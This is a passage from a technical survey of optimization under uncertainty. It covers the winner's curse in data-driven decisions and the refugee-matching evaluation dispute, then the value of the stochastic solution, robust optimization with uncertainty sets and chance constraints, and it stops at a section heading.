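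Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin examined this practice in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, first posted in February 2026. They searched *Management Science* for 2015 to 2024 and got 875 results. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 111 papers, then read those and kept the 55 that estimate a model, optimize on it and report an improvement. In 53 of the 55, the reported gain came from model predictions. Thirty-five used the same model to choose the plan and to value it, and only four trained the valuing model on separate data. The most common defence, in 25 papers, was that the model predicts accurately. The survey covers one journal and only papers whose abstracts claim a gain. It shows how common the method is but not how many of the gains are false.

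Separate data would not have been enough. Let R(x, t) be the model's prediction error for a person with characteristics x under treatment t, so that a positive R means the prediction is too high. Even if separate data produced the plan, the expected predicted value is

true value of the plan + average of R over the treatments that the plan assigns.

Splitting the data removes the part of the error that is random noise, because the noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other. If the model is wrong in the same way on both halves, R is the same in both, so a plan that benefits from the error in one half also scores well in the other.

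In one example from the paper, an analyst chooses a single treatment level t between 0 and 1. Suppose the benefit rises in a straight line to 100 at t = 0.95 and then drops to zero at t = 1. If the analyst fits a straight line through the origin, even to unlimited data, the typical error is only about 13. The fitted line keeps rising, so the analyst chooses t = 1 and expects a benefit of 97.5, but the true benefit is zero. Refitting the line on a second half of the data gives the same prediction, so this check does not reveal the error.

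Their other example uses a model that can represent the truth. A person's outcome is b·x in both location A and location B, but almost everyone in the records went to B, so the data provide little evidence on whether x matters everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, splits the effect equally between these two explanations. The model therefore predicts b·x in B but only half of that in A, and sending people with negative x to A appears to help them. If x has a standard normal distribution, the predicted gain is about 0.2·b per person, while the true gain is zero. Retraining on the other half of the data gives nearly the same model.

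### The dispute over refugee matching

The same paper tests a real application. In 2018, Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed sending refugees to the American locations where a model predicts they are most likely to find work. Narges Ahani and colleagues published a related method in 2021. The two studies reported employment gains of 22 to 75 percent, all calculated from model predictions.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin simulated refugees and 43 locations with statistics from the 2018 study. They made a refugee's chance of employment half a personal effect and half a location effect, so no location suits one person better than another, and no reassignment can raise expected employment when every location is full. They trained the models on 33,000 refugees, optimized the placement of 1,000 others and repeated this 250 times. With gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in 2018, the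 predicted gains were around 60 percent. Two other types of model gave smaller false gains. Retraining on bootstrap samples, as in the 2021 study, reduced the false gain for the trees but left it large. They stress that the simulation shows this way of measuring placements can produce a large gain where there is none, but doesn't prove the real placements useless.

They recommend inverse probability weighting, which uses no predictions. It counts only refugees whom the agency happened to place where the new plan would have, and weights each outcome by one over the probability of that placement. If past placement was random with known probabilities, the estimate is unbiased. But if 43 locations were equally likely, only about 23 refugees in 1,000 would count, so the estimate would be very noisy. Augmented weighting starts from the model's prediction and corrects it with the weighted prediction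 errors of the refugees who count. It usually needs less data, and it remains unbiased even if the model is poor, as long as the probabilities are right and the plan was made from separate data.

The last condition is easy to violate. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested rules that treat a fixed share of people with the highest scores. Training only the outcome model on separate data, while fitting the rule on the evaluation data, made the estimates more optimistic than no separation at all. Fitting the rule on separate data as well reduced the bias by 58 to 92 percent across eight simulated settings, seven of which used the same set of people. However, the estimate then describes the average performance of the fitting procedure, not the performance of the particular rule an organization would deploy.

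The 2018 authors answered with new estimates. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, kept the original placements and valued them by weighting. Actual employment was 33.7 percent:

| Method | Estimated gain, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model predictions, as in 2018 | 13.2 | none given |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
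| Augmented weighting | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| Augmented weighting, local variant | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

They repeated the exercise with newer data, other models and several variations. All 30 estimates were positive, but six of the intervals extended below zero. They conclude from this that the winner's curse did not produce the original gains. They suggest that their models may understate the benefit of the best matches because they pull extreme predictions toward the average.

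This is good evidence against a false gain as large as the simulated one. But the 30 estimates reuse the same few groups of refugees, so they are weaker support than 30 independent estimates would be. The intervals are also too wide to show that the 2018 figure is accurate. An interval of −4.5 to 23.6 points is compatible with no gain and with a gain well above the 13.2 points first reported. The new estimates don't cover the 2021 study.

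## What is lost by planning on average values

Optimizing over many possible outcomes takes more data and computing than solving one model with average values. For the seller, the extra work brings in 53.3, the difference between what the best order earns and what the order based on average demand earns. The same comparison measures the gain in any stochastic program, including those in which the planner can correct the plan later.

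### A decision, an observation and a correction

In a two-stage program, the planner chooses a decision x, observes the uncertain data ξ, and then takes a corrective decision y, the recourse. Walkup and Wets (1967), in *Stochastic Programs with Recourse*, gave an early formal definition. Stated for maximization, it reads:

maximize cᵀx + E[Q(x, ξ)] over x, where Q(x, ξ) = max { qᵀy : Wy ≤ h − Tx, y ≥ 0 }.

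The data q, h and T may depend on ξ. The planner has to pick one x for all outcomes but may pick a different y for each. For the seller, x is the order and y is the number of units sold, which cannot exceed the order or the demand. A power company might build capacity in the first stage and buy electricity from a neighbour in the second if its own plants cannot meet demand.

Let f(x, ξ) = cᵀx + Q(x, ξ), let ξ̄ be the average of ξ, and let x̄ be the nominal solution based on ξ̄. Four values matter:

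| Quantity | Formula | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the nominal problem | f(x̄, ξ̄) | 480 |
| Value of the nominal solution | E[f(x̄, ξ)] | 346.7 |
| Value of the stochastic problem | v* = maxₓ E[f(x, ξ)] | 400 |
| Value with perfect foresight | E[maxₓ f(x, ξ)] | 480 |

With perfect foresight, the seller orders exactly what customers will buy and earns 160, 480 or 800. The value of the stochastic solution (VSS) and the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) are the differences

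VSS = v* − E[f(x̄, ξ)] = 400 − 346.7 = 53.3,

EVPI = E[maxₓ f(x, ξ)] − v* = 480 − 400 = 80.

VSS cannot be negative, because v* is the maximum over a set of decisions that includes x̄. If x̄ leaves no feasible correction for some outcome, its value is minus infinity and VSS is infinite. EVPI cannot be negative either. The best decision for each outcome does at least as well in that outcome as the single decision that achieves v*, so choosing the best decision for each outcome also does at least as well on average.

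The nominal order earns 133.3 less than the predicted 480. Perfect foresight would also happen to earn 480 on average, so the shortfall equals the value of the stochastic solution (VSS) plus the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). Better planning recovers the VSS of 53.3, but only information about demand could recover the EVPI of 80. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* (Avriel and Williams, 1970) describes EVPI as an upper limit on what a survey or other investigation is worth.

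### The farmer problem

The standard textbook case comes from Birge and Louveaux, in *Introduction to Stochastic Programming*. A farmer has 500 acres for wheat, corn and sugar beets, and needs 200 tons of wheat and 240 tons of corn as cattle feed. Gamma-Opt's *The farmer's problem*, a set of open lecture notes, gives the same data:

| | Wheat | Corn | Sugar beets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yield, tons per acre | 2.5 | 3 | 20 |
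| Planting cost, $ per acre | 150 | 230 | 260 |
| Selling price, $ per ton | 170 | 150 | 36 for the first 6,000 tons, then 10 |
| Purchase price, $ per ton | 238 | 210 | none |

The farmer chooses the acreage before knowing the weather, then buys missing feed and sells any surplus. Yields of all three crops are 20 percent above average, average, or 20 percent below average, with equal probability. The published acreages give these profits in dollars:

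| Plan | Acres of wheat, corn, beets | Good year | Average year | Poor year | Mean profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on average yields | 120, 80, 300 | 148,000 | 118,600 | 55,120 | 107,240 |
| Best for all three outcomes | 170, 80, 250 | 167,000 | 109,350 | 48,820 | 108,390 |
| Perfect foresight | different each year | 167,667 | 118,600 | 59,950 | 115,406 |

A farmer who plans on average yields plants just enough beets to fill the quota in an average year, and in a good year has to sell the excess at $10 a ton. Moving one acre from beets to wheat gains $380 in a good year but loses $185 in an average year and $126 in a poor one. If the three are equally likely, the mean gain is $23 an acre, or $1,150 over the 50 acres that the stochastic solution moves from beets to wheat. This $1,150 is the value of the stochastic solution (VSS). The expected value of perfect information (EVPI),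 which is the mean gain from knowing the yields before planting, is $7,016.

The plan with the higher mean earns less in two of the three years, including $6,300 less in the poor year. The seller who orders 100 units likewise accepts a one-in-three chance of earning nothing. Maximizing expected value corrects the error of planning on an average, but it doesn't protect the planner from bad outcomes. A farmer who wanted the highest possible profit in a poor year would plant 100, 25 and 375 acres, which guarantees $59,950 but lowers the mean profit to $86,600.

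### Wide uncertainty with a small VSS

VSS depends on whether uncertainty changes the best decision, not just on the spread of the data. The seller should add units as long as the probability of selling the next one exceeds the purchase price divided by the selling price. At a purchase price of 2, that ratio is 0.2 and the best order is 100. At 5, the ratio is 0.5 and the best order is 60, the same as the nominal solution. VSS is then zero, although demand is as uncertain as before and EVPI has risen to 133.3.

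Birge and Louveaux use another small problem to show that VSS can fall when variance rises. A planner pays 6 per unit of capacity and 10 for every unit by which capacity exceeds or falls short of the need. In both cases below, the need averages 0.5. If the need is 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability, VSS is 1 and EVPI is 0.67. If it is 0 with probability 0.2 and 5/8 otherwise, the variance more than doubles and EVPI triples, but VSS falls to zero.

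In real problems, most of the variation in cost may come from events that the plan can't influence. In the 2022 model from *A Two Stage Stochastic Optimization Model for Port Infrastructure Planning*, the annual cost under perfect foresight ranges from $286 million to $2,336 million across ten demand scenarios, but planning on average demand costs only $21 million (1.7 percent) a year more than the stochastic plan. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is even smaller, at about $4 million, so the planners would gain more by switching from average demand to the full distribution than by then getting a perfect forecast.

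If the best decision is the same for every outcome and no other decision ties with it, VSS and EVPI are both zero. Birge (1979), in *Some Conditions for Optimal Deterministic Solutions to Stochastic Dynamic Linear Programs*, gives conditions under which a deterministic method finds the stochastic optimum. Ties can make VSS positive even when one decision is best for every outcome. In one of Birge's later examples, a single plan is optimal for every outcome, so EVPI is zero, but the average-value model has several optimal plans. If a solver returns the wrong one, VSS is 2.75 on an optimal cost of 4.

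### Bounds that avoid the full problem

Computing VSS exactly requires solving the stochastic program, so it cannot help a planner decide whether to solve it. A simple upper bound is the nominal problem's optimal value minus the true expected value of its solution. It holds if only h and T are random, because the value of any fixed decision is then concave in the data, so its average cannot exceed its value at the average data. The bound is 133.3 for the seller and $11,360 for the farmer, about ten times the farmer's actual VSS. The same bound holds for EVPI when only h is random, the case that Madansky (1960) studied in *Inequalities for Stochastic Linear Programming Problems*, but EVPI can exceed it when T is random too.

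Birge (1982), in *The value of the stochastic solution in stochastic linear programs with fixed recourse*, obtains tighter bounds from smaller programs. The planner picks a reference outcome and pairs it with each of the others. In each pair, the reference outcome keeps its original probability and the other outcome gets the remaining probability. The weighted average of the pairs' optimal values is an upper bound on v*, because the planner can choose a different first-stage decision for each pair. Testing those decisions on the full distribution gives a lower bound.

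With a demand of 60 as the reference, the seller's two pairs have optimal values of 213.3 and 666.7, which average 440. Their optimal orders are 60 and 100, and the better of these is worth 400. So v* lies between 400 and 440, and VSS between 53.3 and 93.3. With a demand of 100 as the reference, both bounds on v* equal 400, and VSS is exactly 53.3. How tight the bounds are therefore depends on the reference outcome. For problems with thousands of outcomes, solving all the pairs still takes a lot of computing.

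### Wrong structure or wrong quantities

A large VSS shows that the nominal solution is poor but not why. *Analyzing the quality of the expected value solution in stochastic programming* (Maggioni and Wallace, 2012) separates two possible causes, choosing the wrong activities and choosing the wrong quantities. One test bans every activity that the nominal solution leaves unused and optimizes the rest over the whole distribution. If the ban doesn't worsen the result, the nominal solution chose the right activities and only the quantities were wrong. Another test requires every first-stage quantity to be at least as large as in the nominal solution. If this requirement doesn't worsen the result, the planner can treat the nominal solution as a minimum and add to it.

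Their results for three small problems are:

| Problem | VSS | Loss if unused activities stay banned | Loss if quantities can only increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking trucks for a cement producer | €57,484 | €23,910 | 0 |
| Making furniture | €277 | 0 | €277 |
| Scheduling power generators | €12,400 | €12,400 | 0 |

(The cement figure is the difference between the two published costs; the printed VSS is 100 lower because of a slip.)

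The cement producer has to book trucks before it knows demand or its plants' output. The nominal solution books 736 trucks from two plants, while the stochastic solution books 1,080 from three. All the nominal bookings are worth keeping, but the producer needs more trucks and a third plant. The furniture maker's nominal solution, by contrast, correctly skips chairs but makes 150 desks where 50 would be best, and the firm can't correct that by making more. In the power problem, the nominal solution shuts down generators that the company may have to restart at high cost when demand rises.

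Measuring these losses also requires the stochastic optimum. Maggioni and Wallace therefore suggest running the tests on small instances and applying the findings to larger ones of the same type. They call this a heuristic because changing a single number in a model can drastically change the value of the stochastic solution (VSS).

### More than two stages

With many stages, it is less clear what it means to follow the nominal solution. *The value of the stochastic solution in multistage problems* (Escudero Bueno, Garín Martín and colleagues, 2007) extends VSS and EVPI to this setting. The planner can fix only the first decision from the average-value model, or the first two, and so on. *The value of information in multi-stage linear stochastic programming* (Maggioni, Allevi and Bertocchi, 2011) describes a paradox that arises when only the first decision is fixed and later decisions may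 adapt to the whole future scenario. The nominal solution can then seem better than the stochastic optimum, because the later decisions use information that nobody has yet.

They avoid this by preventing later decisions from using information about the future, and apply several definitions to a four-stage version of the cement problem with 75 scenarios. The stochastic optimum costs about €1.27 million. Fixing the truck bookings of one, two or three stages raises the cost by 7, 12 or 24 percent, respectively. These percentages are based on the published costs, which don't match two of the printed VSS figures. If the purchases of extra cement material and the number of trucks used are also fixed, the plan becomes infeasible by the second stage, and VSS is infinite.

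A firm is more likely to plan again whenever it learns something. In the rolling-horizon version, the planner carries out the current stage, observes the outcome and solves the model again, using averages only for what is still unknown. In the cement case, this costs 21 percent more than the optimum. Regular updating recovers little here because each new plan still treats the remaining future as certain.

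### Recent applications

*Charging station location planning for electric trucks under demand and grid uncertainty* (2026) finds a VSS below 1 percent in its smallest test cases. It gives a lower and an upper bound for each VSS because the solver stopped before proving its plans optimal. *Production Planning Under Demand and Endogenous Supply Uncertainty* (2025) studies a problem in which the plan itself affects the uncertainty of supply. It computes separate VSS values using average yields, average demands and both together, which helps a planner see which source of uncertainty most needs modelling. *A Stochastic Programming Approach for Electric Vehicle Charging Network Design* (2017) reports improvements in access to public charging of up to 10.56 percent when electric vehicles have a 3 percent market share and up to 7.69 percent when they have 5 percent.

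The 2017 figures are the best of five runs on sampled scenarios, so they may overstate the stochastic model's advantage. The value of the stochastic solution (VSS) is the optimality gap of the nominal solution, and Mak and colleagues showed that sampling overstates such gaps on average.

### A known distribution

A larger sample reduces this error, but VSS still assumes that the planner's distribution is correct. It measures the loss from replacing that distribution with a single point and excludes any loss from having the wrong distribution. Römisch and Wets note that planners often don't know the distribution precisely.

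In the farmer problem, a stochastic plan can earn less than the nominal solution if it assumes the wrong distribution. Birge and Louveaux also solve the problem with each yield spread evenly between 80 and 120 percent of its average, which keeps the averages the same but makes extreme yields less common. The best plan then has about 136 acres of wheat, 85 of corn and 279 of beets, and earns roughly $111,240 on average. A farmer who wrongly assumed the three equally likely outcomes would plant 170, 80 and 250 acres and earn $108,630. The nominal solution, which uses only average yields, would earn $110,080. The stochastic plan therefore earns $1,450 less than the nominal solution, although it would earn $1,150 more under the distribution it assumed.

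## Uncertainty sets and guaranteed feasibility

A planner who uses robust optimization cannot pick the wrong distribution, as the farmer did, because the method needs only an uncertainty set U, the parameter values for which every constraint must hold. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, call the resulting problem the robust counterpart. For a linear program with one uncertain constraint, it reads:

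maximize cᵀx over x, subject to aᵀx ≤ b for all a in U.

An uncertain objective can be written in the same form. The planner maximizes an extra variable t and requires t to be at most the objective value for every parameter in the set.

Suppose the seller has 120 in cash and the purchase price may be anywhere between 1.80 and 2.20. The highest price is the worst case, so the robust counterpart limits the order to 120/2.20, or 54 whole units. Now suppose the price is certain to be 2 and cash does not limit the order, but demand may be anywhere between 20 and 100. Profit is lowest when demand is 20. An order of 20 guarantees a profit of 160, and every other order guarantees less.

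Ben-Tal and Nemirovski were concerned with hard constraints, which a plan must satisfy whatever the data turn out to be. A chemical plant, for example, can't use more of an intermediate product than its earlier stages have made. The set can also come from engineering judgement. In one of their examples, a cantilever arm designed for a single load deformed more than 3,000 times as much under a force one tenth the size that acted elsewhere. They chose U to be the smallest ellipsoid containing the design load and all such small forces. The robust arm withstood all these loads and was only 0.24 percent less stiff under the design load.

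### From infinitely many constraints to a few

A set such as an interval of prices contains infinitely many values, so the robust counterpart has infinitely many constraints. All of them hold if the worst one does:

max { aᵀx : a in U } ≤ b.

The left-hand side is itself a maximization over a, with x fixed. Linear programming solvers don't accept a constraint that contains a maximization, but duality can remove it. Every linear maximization problem that has an optimum has a dual, a minimization problem with the same optimal value. The minimum of the dual is at most b exactly when some feasible choice of the dual variables gives a value of at most b. The planner can therefore add the dual variables to the model and solve for them along with x.

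The budget of uncertainty that Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, introduced shows how this works. Each uncertain coefficient aⱼ lies within âⱼ of its estimate āⱼ, and at most Γ of the n uncertain coefficients take their worst values together. Let dⱼ = âⱼ·|xⱼ| be the largest effect that an error in coefficient j can have. With x fixed, the inner problem is to find the worst total effect:

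maximize Σ dⱼzⱼ, subject to Σ zⱼ ≤ Γ and 0 ≤ zⱼ ≤ 1,

where zⱼ is the error as a fraction of its maximum. The solution sets zⱼ = 1 for the Γ largest effects. (If Γ is not a whole number, one more coefficient moves part of the way.) The dual is:

minimize Γλ + Σ pⱼ, subject to λ + pⱼ ≥ dⱼ, λ ≥ 0 and pⱼ ≥ 0.

Substituting this into the original constraint gives

Σ āⱼxⱼ + Γλ + Σ pⱼ ≤ b, with λ + pⱼ ≥ dⱼ, λ ≥ 0 and pⱼ ≥ 0.

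The absolute value in dⱼ is the only nonlinear part. A standard reformulation replaces |xⱼ| with a variable yⱼ satisfying −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ, which gives an ordinary linear program.

Allen Soyster's 1973 model corresponds to a box, in which all coefficients may take their worst values together. Setting them all to those values solves the inner problem and makes the protection term the sum of all the dⱼ. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, and independently El Ghaoui and colleagues, proposed ellipsoids. If uⱼ is the error as a fraction of âⱼ, the simplest ellipsoid requires Σ uⱼ² ≤ Ω². The total effect is largest when each uⱼ is proportional to the coefficient's effect, which makes the protection term Ω√(Σ dⱼ²).

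| Uncertainty set | Protection term added to Σ āⱼxⱼ | Robust counterpart of a linear program |
|---|---|---|
| Box (Soyster) | Σ dⱼ | Linear program |
| Ellipsoid (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski) | Ω·√(Σ dⱼ²) | Conic quadratic program |
| Budget (Bertsimas and Sim) | Sum of the Γ largest dⱼ | Linear program |

A conic quadratic program has constraints on the length of a vector. Solvers handle large ones well, but whole-number decisions make them much harder to solve, which was a main reason for introducing the budget set. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2011) reports that when a budget limits the uncertain costs, a planner can solve the robust version of a problem such as finding the shortest route by solving at most n + 1 ordinary versions. If the set is instead a list of two possible cost vectors, the shortest-route problem becomes NP-hard, meaning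 no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly. For quadratic constraints, a single ellipsoid leads to a solvable semidefinite program, but a polyhedron or several intersecting ellipsoids make the problem NP-hard.

Robust counterparts can be much faster to solve than models with explicit probabilities. In the same survey, 600 robust portfolio problems with ten risky assets took just under ten minutes in total. Eight exact versions, which limited the probability of a loss over 300 historical months, took about 5.2 hours.

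### Bounds on the probability of a violation

The solution is guaranteed to be feasible for any errors within the set. A planner who knows a little about the errors can also bound the probability that errors outside the set violate a constraint. This usually requires assuming only that the errors are independent, symmetric around zero and never larger than âⱼ.

Write s for √(Σ dⱼ²) and let m be the safety margin, meaning the amount by which the left-hand side may exceed its estimate. For any θ > 0,

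P(total error ≥ m) ≤ e^(−θm) · E[e^(θ · total error)] ≤ e^(−θm + θ²s²/2).

The right-hand step uses independence, because it treats the expectation as a product with one factor per coefficient. The best choice, θ = m/s², gives exp(−m²/(2s²)). The ellipsoid has a margin of Ωs, so the probability of a violation is at most

exp(−Ω²/2).

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski gave this bound in their NETLIB paper. For the budget set, Bertsimas and Sim used a similar argument to obtain exp(−Γ²/(2n)). They also proved a tighter bound:

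B(n, Γ) = 2⁻ⁿ · [ (1 − μ)·C(n, ⌊ν⌋) + Σ C(n, l) ], with the sum over l from ⌊ν⌋ + 1 to n.

Here ν = (n + Γ)/2, ⌊ν⌋ is ν rounded down, μ = ν − ⌊ν⌋, and C(n, l) is the number of ways to choose l things from n. If ν is a whole number, B is the probability that heads outnumber tails by at least Γ in n tosses of a fair coin. The worst case is errors that behave like these tosses, always taking one of their two extreme values, so no better bound can hold for every distribution that meets the assumptions.

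Suppose a carrier has selected 100 items for a truck, each weighing 10 plus or minus 2, and wants at most a 1 percent chance of overloading it. The estimated load is 1,000, every dⱼ is 2, and s is 20.

- The box needs a margin of 100 · 2 = 200.
- For the ellipsoid, exp(−Ω²/2) = 0.01 gives Ω = 3.035 and a margin of about 60.7.
- For the budget, the simple bound requires Γ = 30.35 and gives the same 60.7. The tighter bound requires only Γ = 24.3 and a margin of 48.6.

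The values of Γ that Bertsimas and Sim list for other numbers of coefficients give these margins, again for errors of up to 2 and a 1 percent bound:

| Uncertain items | Γ, tighter bound | Margin, box | Margin, ellipsoid cut off by the box | Margin, budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 20 | 19.2 | 16.4 |
| 100 | 24.3 | 200 | 60.7 | 48.6 |
| 200 | 33.9 | 400 | 85.8 | 67.8 |
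| 2,000 | 105 | 4,000 | 271.4 | 210 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the margin needs to grow only with the square root of the number of items, while the box margin grows in proportion to the number of items. With five items, the margin cannot be smaller than the box margin, because all five errors can be at their maximum with probability 1/32, about 3 percent. The ellipsoid alone would require a margin of 13.6, more than the worst case. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski therefore also used the intersection of the ellipsoid and the box, which keeps the problem conic quadratic.

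The budget margin is the smallest here because all items have equal errors. Suppose instead that 24 items can be off by 2 and the other 76 by only 0.1. The budget margin hardly changes, at 48.0, because it still covers the 24 largest errors. The ellipsoid margin falls to 29.9 because it depends on the size of every error.

Both bounds hold even for the least favourable distribution, so the margins they give are larger than necessary for milder ones. If each weight is uniformly distributed between 8 and 12, a margin of 48.6 fails only about once in 90,000 loads, and a margin of 27 would be enough for a 1 percent risk.

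The bound can hold even when the actual data fall outside the uncertainty set. If each of the 100 items is off by exactly 2 in one direction or the other, all 100 errors are at their limit on every trip, although the budget allows only about 24. The truck is still overloaded on only 0.6 percent of trips, because the errors mostly cancel. *Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization* (Zhu and Bertsimas, 2025) therefore advises against sets that contain every possible outcome and recommends testing plans on data drawn from a distribution that extends beyond the set.

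### Errors with a common source

Errors do not cancel in this way when they have a common cause. Suppose the carrier weighed all the items on the same faulty scale. Each item's error of up to 2 is then the sum of a shared part, which is either plus 1 for every item or minus 1 for every item, and a separate part of plus or minus 1. Each individual error is still symmetric and within its limits, but the shared part adds 100 to the load half the time, so a margin of 48.6 fails on half of trips instead of at most 1 percent. Even if only a tenth of each error is shared, the margin fails on 3.3 percent of trips. Selecting more items makes the problem worse, because the total shared error grows in proportion to their number.

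Bertsimas and Sim proposed a correlated model for such cases:

aⱼ = āⱼ + Σₖ ηₖgₖⱼ.

The sources of error ηₖ are independent, symmetric and between −1 and 1, and gₖⱼ is the effect of source k on coefficient j. The budget now limits how many sources take their worst values together, and the protection term is the sum of the Γ largest values of |Σⱼ gₖⱼxⱼ|. The truck has 101 sources, of which the scale can add 100 to the load and each of the other 100 can add 1. A 1 percent bound requires Γ = 24.4, so the margin is 100 + 23.4 = 123.4. This is two and a half times the margin for independent errors but well below the box's margin of 200.

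This model requires the carrier to know that the scale is a source of error and how large its effect can be. A weaker guarantee requires only the means and covariances. If the margin is Δ standard deviations of the total error, the survey bounds the risk at 1/(1 + Δ²), so a 1 percent risk takes 9.95 standard deviations instead of 3.035. For 100 uncorrelated weights with a standard deviation of 2, the margin is 199, almost as large as the box's margin. It is this large because uncorrelated errors can still depend on each other in ways that make large totals more likely.

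The classical guarantees assume independence. *Smooth Uncertainty Sets* (Goldberg, Poss and Shtern, 2025) limits how much two related parameters may differ, in addition to limiting each one separately. Such parameters include delays on neighbouring roads, wind speeds in successive hours and oxygen levels in adjacent parts of a tumour. Experts can often state these limits even when there are too few data to estimate correlations. In the paper's experiments, the solutions performed about as well as those from ellipsoids and took much less time to compute. The limits help most when related errors enter a constraint with opposite signs, since the errors then largely cancel. They change nothing in the truck example, because all the items can be 2 too heavy with no difference between their errors.

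### Building the set from data

Planners can use past observations to choose the size and shape of the uncertainty set. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) distinguishes sets based on statistical information from sets based on representations learned from data.

Conformal prediction is a simple way to set the size of an uncertainty set. Suppose the seller has recorded 19 past demands and the next one comes from the same process. Each of the 20 is equally likely to be the lowest, so the next demand has at most a 5 percent chance of falling below all the recorded ones. The set of all demands at or above the recorded minimum therefore has at least a 95 percent chance of containing the next demand. For data with many coefficients, the planner gives each past observation a score, such as its distance from a forecast, and makes the set large enough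 to include the required share of scores.

A plan that is feasible for the whole set then satisfies all its constraints together with at least the same probability. The coefficients within one observation may depend on each other in any way, so a faulty scale does not invalidate the guarantee as long as it also affected the past observations. However, the observations themselves must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and a trend in demand would violate this condition.

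The set now has to contain the actual data most of the time, and a badly chosen shape can lead to an unnecessarily large safety margin. If every item is off by exactly 2, a ball around the estimates must have a radius of 10 in units of the maximum error to contain the data, and its margin is 200. A set that limits only the total weight needs a margin of about 48 when the errors are independent. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) therefore fits the shape to the decision, learning the flat faces of a polyhedral set by directly minimizing the loss that the robust plan would incur. But a shape chosen because it did well on one sample tends to leave out unfavourable outcomes that happened to be rare in that sample. This resembles the optimizer's curse, in which choosing the option with the best estimate tends to select an overestimated one. A second calibration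 on independent data restores the probability guarantee.

*Two-Stage Data-Driven Contextual Robust Optimization* (2025), which deals with energy applications, narrows the uncertainty set using conditions observed on the day, so the plan need not allow for outcomes that those conditions make implausible. The conditions may leave the set empty, in which case the method gives no protection.

Records often consist of a limited list of past cases, and a plan that protects against them can be hard to compute, as in the shortest-route problem. Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026), in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, replace the list with a budget set, chosen to guarantee how close the resulting plan's value is to the best achievable for the original list. The construction uses only the geometry of the data, so it applies to any underlying problem. In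 their tests it took little computing time, and the guarantees were close to optimal.

### Decisions that react to what happens

In the robust models so far, the planner fixes every decision before learning anything. This can rule out all plans even when each possible case has a good one. In an example from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, two nonnegative quantities must add up to 1 and satisfy

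a·x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + (2 − a)·x₂ ≥ 1,

where a lies between 0.5 and 1.5. If a is at least 1, the plan x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 works, and otherwise x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 does. No plan works for every a, because a = 0.5 forces x₁ to be zero and a = 1.5 forces x₂ to be zero. The robust counterpart checks each constraint against its own worst case, although here the two worst cases can't occur together. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski proved that for bounded problems this gap disappears if each constraint has its own separate uncertainty. The value of the robust plan then equals the optimal value in the worst single case.

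*Adjustable Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* (Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues, 2004) introduced adjustable robust optimization, which allows recourse, as two-stage stochastic programs do. Suppose the seller has promised to serve all demand, which may be anything from 20 to 100, and can buy units at 2 each now or at 5 each once demand is known. If the seller must fix the sizes of both orders in advance, the orders must total at least 100. Buying all 100 units now is cheapest, and the guaranteed profit is zero. If the seller can choose the second order after learning the demand D, the seller can order 20 units now and D − 20 later, for a profit of 5D + 60, which is at least 160.

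A general adjustable decision can be any function of the data, and finding the best function is intractable in most cases. Planners therefore often restrict the search to linear decision rules, also known as affine policies. In the example, the later order takes the form y(D) = v + wD, and the planner chooses v and w along with the first order. All constraints are then linear in D, so checking them at D = 20 and D = 100 is enough, and the problem is again a linear program. With several uncertain parameters, the dual substitution works as before, provided that no uncertain coefficient multiplies the later decision.

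The seller loses nothing through this restriction, since D − 20 is linear. A seller who already has 60 units would do best to buy nothing until demand passes 60, but a linear rule can't bend there. The cheapest linear rule that never runs short buys (D − 20)/2 units, including 20 useless ones when demand is 60. In Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's example, the right reaction jumps at a = 1, and no linear rule is feasible. According to *Beyond Worst-case* (2017), linear rules can be far from optimal in the worst case but have come close to the optimum in a broad range of computational experiments. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) lists quadratic, piecewise linear and piecewise constant rules as alternatives, the last of which also suit whole-number decisions.

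Zhu and Bertsimas point out that decisions that react to uncertain data can become impossible to carry out when the data fall outside the uncertainty set. In their example, the forecast is 2 units of renewable power in each of two periods, and supply may differ from the forecast by at most 1 unit in total. A fixed plan has to allow for a missing unit in each period, so it guarantees the use of only 2 units, while linear rules guarantee 3. But one of these rules assigns 1 + u units to a particular use, where u is the deviation in supply. If supply falls short by more than 1 unit, the rule calls for a negative amount of power. The seller's rule has the same defect, since it would order −10 units if demand were only 10.

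They recommend a larger uncertainty set for the constraints that must never fail, such as the ban on negative amounts, and a smaller one for those that have a backup. In the power example, the planner then spreads the adjustment evenly over two uses. The plan still guarantees 3 units, and its amounts stay nonnegative even if the supply drops to zero.

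## Constraints that must hold with a chosen probability

With an uncertainty set, the planner chooses the set first and then works out how likely a violation is. A chance constraint reverses the order. The planner chooses an acceptable probability of violation ε and looks for the best decision that respects it:

maximize f(x) over x, subject to P( g(x, ξ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − ε.

In a 1958 paper on heating oil, Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Gifford Symonds introduced constraints that must hold with a chosen probability. Nemirovski and Shapiro's *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (2006) describes them as a compromise, because protection against every possible outcome can be too costly or even impossible.

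### The normal case

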